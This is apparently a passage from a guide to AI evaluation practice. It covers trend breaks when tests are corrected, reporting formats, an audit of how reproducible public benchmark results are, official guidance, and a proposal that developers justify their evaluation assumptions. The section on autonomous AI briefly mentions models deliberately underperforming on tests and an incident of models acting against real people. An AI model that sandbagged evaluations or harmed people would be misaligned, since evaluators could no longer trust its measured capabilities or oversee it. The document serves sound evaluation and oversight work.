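New reference data or a repaired test makes a score more accurate but harder to compare with earlier scores. The analysts who investigated NAEP's 1986 results advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Zwick (1992) explains that this advice is hard to follow because an assessment also has to keep up with what schools teach and with better ways of testing.

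NAEP dealt with this by running two series. One preserved comparisons with reading results from 1970–71. The other used a different scale and has reading trends from 1992. The National Assessment Governing Board notes that the two series' trend lines do not quite match where they overlap.

Keeping an AI test unchanged is less effective because models may learn its items. METR's second trial had a similar problem, because more programmers were withholding some tasks and the same procedure therefore measured a different set.

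A better approach is to run the old and corrected versions of a test on the same models for a while. Suppose model A scored 60% on the old test, and its successor, model B, scores 75% on the corrected one. The apparent gain is 15 points. If A scores 66% on the corrected test, the gain is nine points, and the correction accounts for the other six.

For a decision about safety, the evaluator should use the corrected score even if it breaks the trend, because scores that share the same error don't help in deciding whether a model is dangerous. A claim about progress requires an overlap, meaning at least one model scored under both the old and corrected versions of the evaluation. If the provider has withdrawn model A and nobody saved outputs that the evaluator can regrade, the evaluator should start a new trend line with model B.

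## Published formats, official requirements and outside review

An assumption record is most useful when people outside the evaluation team can read and challenge it. Researchers have proposed around ten standard formats for publishing details of AI evaluations, and official bodies have begun to set out what evaluators should document. Several of the formats have nearly the same name, and few have a separate place to record assumptions.

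### Formats with similar names

Two formats share the name BenchmarkCard. The older one describes a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring, known limitations and unsuitable uses. A tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to fill in this format from papers and data repositories, then checks the result for factual errors. The newer one, by Raman and colleagues, is a form for comparing a benchmark's assumptions with a planned use.

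Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card covers the theory behind a score. It is unrelated to *Evaluation Cards*, a project that Reuel, Chim and colleagues published in June 2026. The cards in that project are public web pages that software assembles from existing databases of models, benchmarks and results.

| Format | What it describes | What it records about assumptions | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
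| BenchmarkCards (older format) | A benchmark | Known limitations, unsuitable uses, how to interpret scores | A language model can, from published material |
| BenchmarkCard (Raman and colleagues) | A benchmark and a planned use | Assumptions about the task and the outcome, and whether they hold in that use | The benchmark's makers, then the user |
| Evaluation Card (Jo and Wilson) | How answers become a score | The theory of capability, and which conditions stayed fixed | The evaluator |
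| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | A published score | Limitations copied from the benchmark's card, and a list of missing details | Software |

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) surveys recent work and finds persistent weaknesses in reproducibility, accessibility and governance in how researchers report evaluations. It proposes Evaluation Disclosure Cards, which should help researchers and practitioners and give them a practical basis for meeting new governance requirements.

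Eval Factsheets (2025) is a questionnaire about an evaluation, modelled on an earlier one about datasets. STREAM, which started with chemical and biological tests, is a standard for what AI developers should disclose about evaluations in the reports they publish with their models. Reuel and colleagues compared EvalCards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM with their own format. They judged that each covers part of what an evaluation report needs, but that none also stores data from individual runs or descriptions of benchmarks.

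The information a form can contain depends on who fills it in. Software can copy a setting from a log or a limitation from a paper, but not an assumption that nobody wrote down. The evaluator knows more about the test but may want the result to look good. Raman and colleagues divide the work between a benchmark's makers and its users, which makes sense because the makers seldom know where people will use the benchmark, and the users seldom know how the makers chose the questions.

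### From 730 recommendations to 28 fields

Reuel and colleagues began with a preregistered review of advice on evaluating AI. They found 748 candidate papers and reports, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations. Of these, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, 21% reliability and validity, and 5% monitoring after deployment (a recommendation could count under several headings). They suggest that the field sees the weaknesses of AI evaluation more as failures of disclosure than of practice. This pattern may partly result from how they selected papers, because they deliberately included ones that propose reporting standards.

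The checklist based on these recommendations has five stages: design, preparation, the run, later use, and publication. It covers much of what belongs in an assumption record. For example, evaluators should state which decisions depend on the results and which events would require a new evaluation. They should also explain their statistical assumptions, how they checked them, and how a violation would change the interpretation.

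The website uses a much shorter list of 28 fields, limited to information that published sources are likely to contain. Reuel and colleagues argue that asking evaluators to complete another form would repeat a mistake, because few evaluators used the earlier ones. But the 28 fields leave out most of the decisions evaluators make before and during a run, when many assumptions enter.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results (the abstract gives 10). Several complained that a benchmark's name and a score leave out too much, so the website traces each score through up to five levels. For instance, a reported score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. Three organisations have published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

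For each score, the website shows whether the record contains basic details for rerunning the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. It doesn't combine these into a grade.

### The audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues applied this system to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper's abstract reports 101,843 results, but its main text reports 101,955. The *Quickstart* guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, also gives 101,955 results for June 2026, but counts 632 benchmarks. These differences are too small to affect the findings.

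Of 50,461 results, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For most tests, the system checked for only two details: the temperature, which controls randomness, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also checked for the plan and limits of the run, and none of those results included them.

The true share of results that nobody could reproduce might be higher than 96.5%, because a record could contain both settings and still omit the wording of the prompt. It might also be lower, because an evaluator may have published a setting that never reached the database. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) went to the papers themselves and confirms that there is a gap in reporting. Of the 55 papers it examined on systems built from several language-model steps, 75% lacked controls on randomness.

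Developers' own records were less complete than outsiders'. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both groups, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of the difference may be because outsiders often use standard testing software that logs these settings automatically, whereas a developer's score may come from an announcement.

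The second finding is easier to misread. The median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, or about three of the 28 fields, but this probably reflects how many benchmarks the tool had processed more than how much their makers had written. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically generated BenchmarkCard, which supplies many of the fields, so the median benchmark had no card. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 had results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the rest.

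The third finding is that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had only one reporter, so hardly anyone had checked anyone else's figure. Most of the results came from outsiders rather than the models' developers. When the system could compare scores from different organisations, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 comparisons (51.9%).

Some of those differences could be due to chance, which the 5% rule doesn't account for. If two organisations each drew 100 questions at random from the same large pool and tested a model that can answer 70% of the pool correctly, their scores would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. Other differences may come from ambiguous model labels. One of the largest gaps on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", but that name covers models of very different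 sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

The database has since grown. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* counts 134,652 combinations and finds that 78% of results leave out a set-up detail. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the Coalition also changed the rule. According to the Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the system now looks for eight kinds of detail but skips those that don't apply, and it accepts any of several fields as evidence for each. For example, a limit on the number of messages now counts as information about output length. To measure progress, someone would have to apply one rule to both sets of data.

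### What a complete card can leave out

MMLU-Pro is well documented, with 26 of the 28 fields on its card filled in, but people left out a basic setting when reporting 98% of the scores on it.

A complete card can also omit the assumption that matters most. None of the 28 fields is specifically about contamination. A benchmark's makers can mention it as a limitation, but the completeness score is the same whether they do or not, so a benchmark whose answers are widely available online could score 100%. Reuel and colleagues plan to add a field for this. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as evidence of a good evaluation.

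No list of fields will solve this entirely, because some assumptions are specific to one decision. In the worked record for the billing software, customers' bug reports often lacked the steps needed to reproduce the bug. Raman and colleagues' card would probably have caught that, because it includes a question about whether the examples contain all the necessary information. But it has no question about the average cost of fixing a bad patch, which the company's decision also depended on. Evaluators should use a standard card for the facts every reader needs, and attach their own record of the assumptions behind the particular claim.

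### What official bodies ask for

Most official documents on this subject are advice. NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft first asks evaluators to define their objectives and select benchmarks that meet them, in effect stating the claim before choosing the test. It then covers running the evaluation and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers from Princeton University commented that accuracy alone is not enough and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

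NIST's separate report on statistical models is more explicit about assumptions. According to Future Ethics' summary, evaluators should choose a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions. A third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's goals. It was also released as a draft, with comments open until October.

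The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 is advice for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. Several of its recommendations would produce evidence for an assumption record:

- Write down what each benchmark claims to measure, how accurate that claim is, and whether the benchmark measures the construct directly or only predicts it.
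- Check a model used as a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.
- Record every change to the prompts and settings, with the reason and the effect.
- Keep full logs, along with the model's version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.
- Adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another.

The last recommendation prevents an evaluator from tuning the prompts to the questions that produce the score, but it makes the score less precise. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score. If the model passes 70% of them, the margin of error is seven to nine percentage points, compared with four for the full set. The Network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with thousands of items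 can keep a much larger share for the final result.

The Network's advice is weaker on how to tell whether a provider is serving a degraded version of a model. It recommends comparing results on a small exploratory set with published scores, but suggests using only two to five items. If degradation had cut a model's pass rate from 70% to 50%, the model would still pass at least three of five items half the time. Five items can reveal a model that hardly works, but not a moderate decline.

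The Network's guide excludes the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in it and still have no support for the final steps from a score to a decision.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, along with summaries of those assessments. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those who don't sign the code must show compliance in another way.

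The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result has the cause the evaluators think it has. External validity means that the result holds in real-world conditions. A developer can't demonstrate either without defending assumptions such as "the model behaves in use as it did in the test". The three terms don't specify how much evidence is enough, and a developer and a regulator are most likely to disagree about that.

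### A proposal to make developers justify their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that any regulation that relies on evaluations should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They list three assumptions about testing an existing model and seven about using tests to foresee dangers in future models, and say the list is not exhaustive.

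| Models | Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous AI |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous AI |
| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous AI |
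| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous AI |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure early warning abilities well | Much as for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous abilities can't develop without those early abilities | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the early abilities adequately | Much as for existing models |
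| Future | The gap between early and dangerous abilities is big enough for evaluators to react | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers have to report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not without a track record, which doesn't yet exist |

Misuse is easier to evaluate because evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers: they need to find the routes an attacker could find and get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They can also gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the normal one. This advantage mostly disappears if the developer releases the model's weights, because attackers can then retrain the model too. It also shrinks when the attacker is a government with a large budget.

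Evaluators have no such yardstick for an AI system that might cause harm on its own initiative. The system may find a way to cause harm that no person would think of, or succeed without the skills that the proxy tasks measure. It may also underperform deliberately. AISI's July 2026 incident is a modest example of the first problem, because experienced evaluators hadn't expected the models to act against real people.

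Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulation could require a developer to stop development, and some deployments, if evaluations show that a system is too likely to be dangerous. It could also require a halt, even if tests have found nothing wrong, when the developer doesn't list its assumptions or reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

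### Objections and replies

The EvalEval Coalition describes the disclosures it asks of developers as mostly low-cost, which is plausible for settings that are already in a log, but testing an assumption takes more work. In the billing example, programmers had to recheck 60 patches at $60 each, for a total of $3,600. That is reasonable before letting software change customers' bills, but excessive for an internal experiment. Testing only the assumptions that the conclusion depends on keeps the cost down, but the Network acknowledges that it's an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first.

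Publishing assumptions could also help attackers. For example, they could learn where to look from the sentence "We did not test whether the model can help with this method." Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold such details from the public while experts still reviewed them. A useful addition, mentioned in Reuel and colleagues' checklist, is for the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of a private document, which is a short code calculated from the text. A reviewer who later sees the document can recalculate the code, which will almost certainly differ if a word has changed. The hash shows that the developer didn't rewrite its assumptions after seeing the results, but not that the assumptions were sound.

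Developers can end up filling in forms mechanically, especially if a complete form is enough to get approval. Asking for the result that would refute each assumption makes this harder, because vague entries stand out. Reviewers can also check a few entries against the original evidence. If four of a record's 20 entries have no evidence or evidence that doesn't support them, a reviewer who checks five entries at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four. Developers who know about these checks have a good reason to be careful with every entry.

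The most serious difficulty with Barnett and Thiergart's standard is that it may be impossible for any evaluation to meet. To be 95% sure that ten independent assumptions all hold, a developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. Nobody can be that confident of having thought of every route to harm, for example. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions at all, so a strict version of the rule would stop work on the most capable models now.

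Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that consequence and say that if nobody can show a system is safe, the problem is with the system rather than the standard. This is persuasive if evaluations are the only evidence of safety and the possible harm is catastrophic, but less so if a developer also has safeguards that would work even against a capable model, because the safety argument then doesn't depend on every assumption about the tests being true. Barnett and Thiergart also don't weigh the downsides of a halt, including the possibility that less careful developers would carry on.

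A more moderate rule would first bar a developer from using a claim as evidence of safety if it can't justify an assumption the claim depends on. Whether the developer must also stop would depend on its other evidence and how bad the harm could be. Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this rule, since they want evaluations to continue even when nobody can justify the assumptions, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe. The moderate rule would be easier to adopt, but it would give regulators more discretion, which a developer could exploit by offering one weak argument after another.

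### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer seldom has time to repeat an evaluation, but can usually find the weak points of a record in a day or two by asking its authors these questions:

1. What exactly do you conclude from the score, and what will somebody do because of it? If the authors can't name a decision, nobody can tell which assumptions are load-bearing.
2. Did you test the version that people will use? Developers sometimes report scores from an earlier version, or from a set-up with different tools or safeguards.
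3. Which step from the score to the decision has the fewest entries? It is often the last one, because the people who ran the test may know little about how others will use the result.
4. For each load-bearing assumption, what result would have changed your mind, and when did you write that down?
5. How hard did you look? "We found no cheating" means little if the authors read ten transcripts.
6. What did you run and leave out? The answer should include abandoned prompts, earlier versions of the model and whole evaluations that nobody published. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* reminds readers that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety.
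7. Which entries would fail together, for example because they all rely on the same grader?
8. If your claim depends on a low score, who might get a higher one, and with what budget?
9. Has anyone who doesn't work for you obtained the same result? If so, find out whether they used the same test code, because they may have repeated the same mistake.
10. May I choose one entry and see the raw outputs behind it? The reviewer should choose an entry that would reverse the decision if it were false, and regrade a random sample without looking at the original grades.
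11. What has changed since the date on each entry, and who was supposed to notice?
12. Which assumption worries you most? The authors usually know where they cut corners, and if their answer isn't in the record, the reviewer should ask why.
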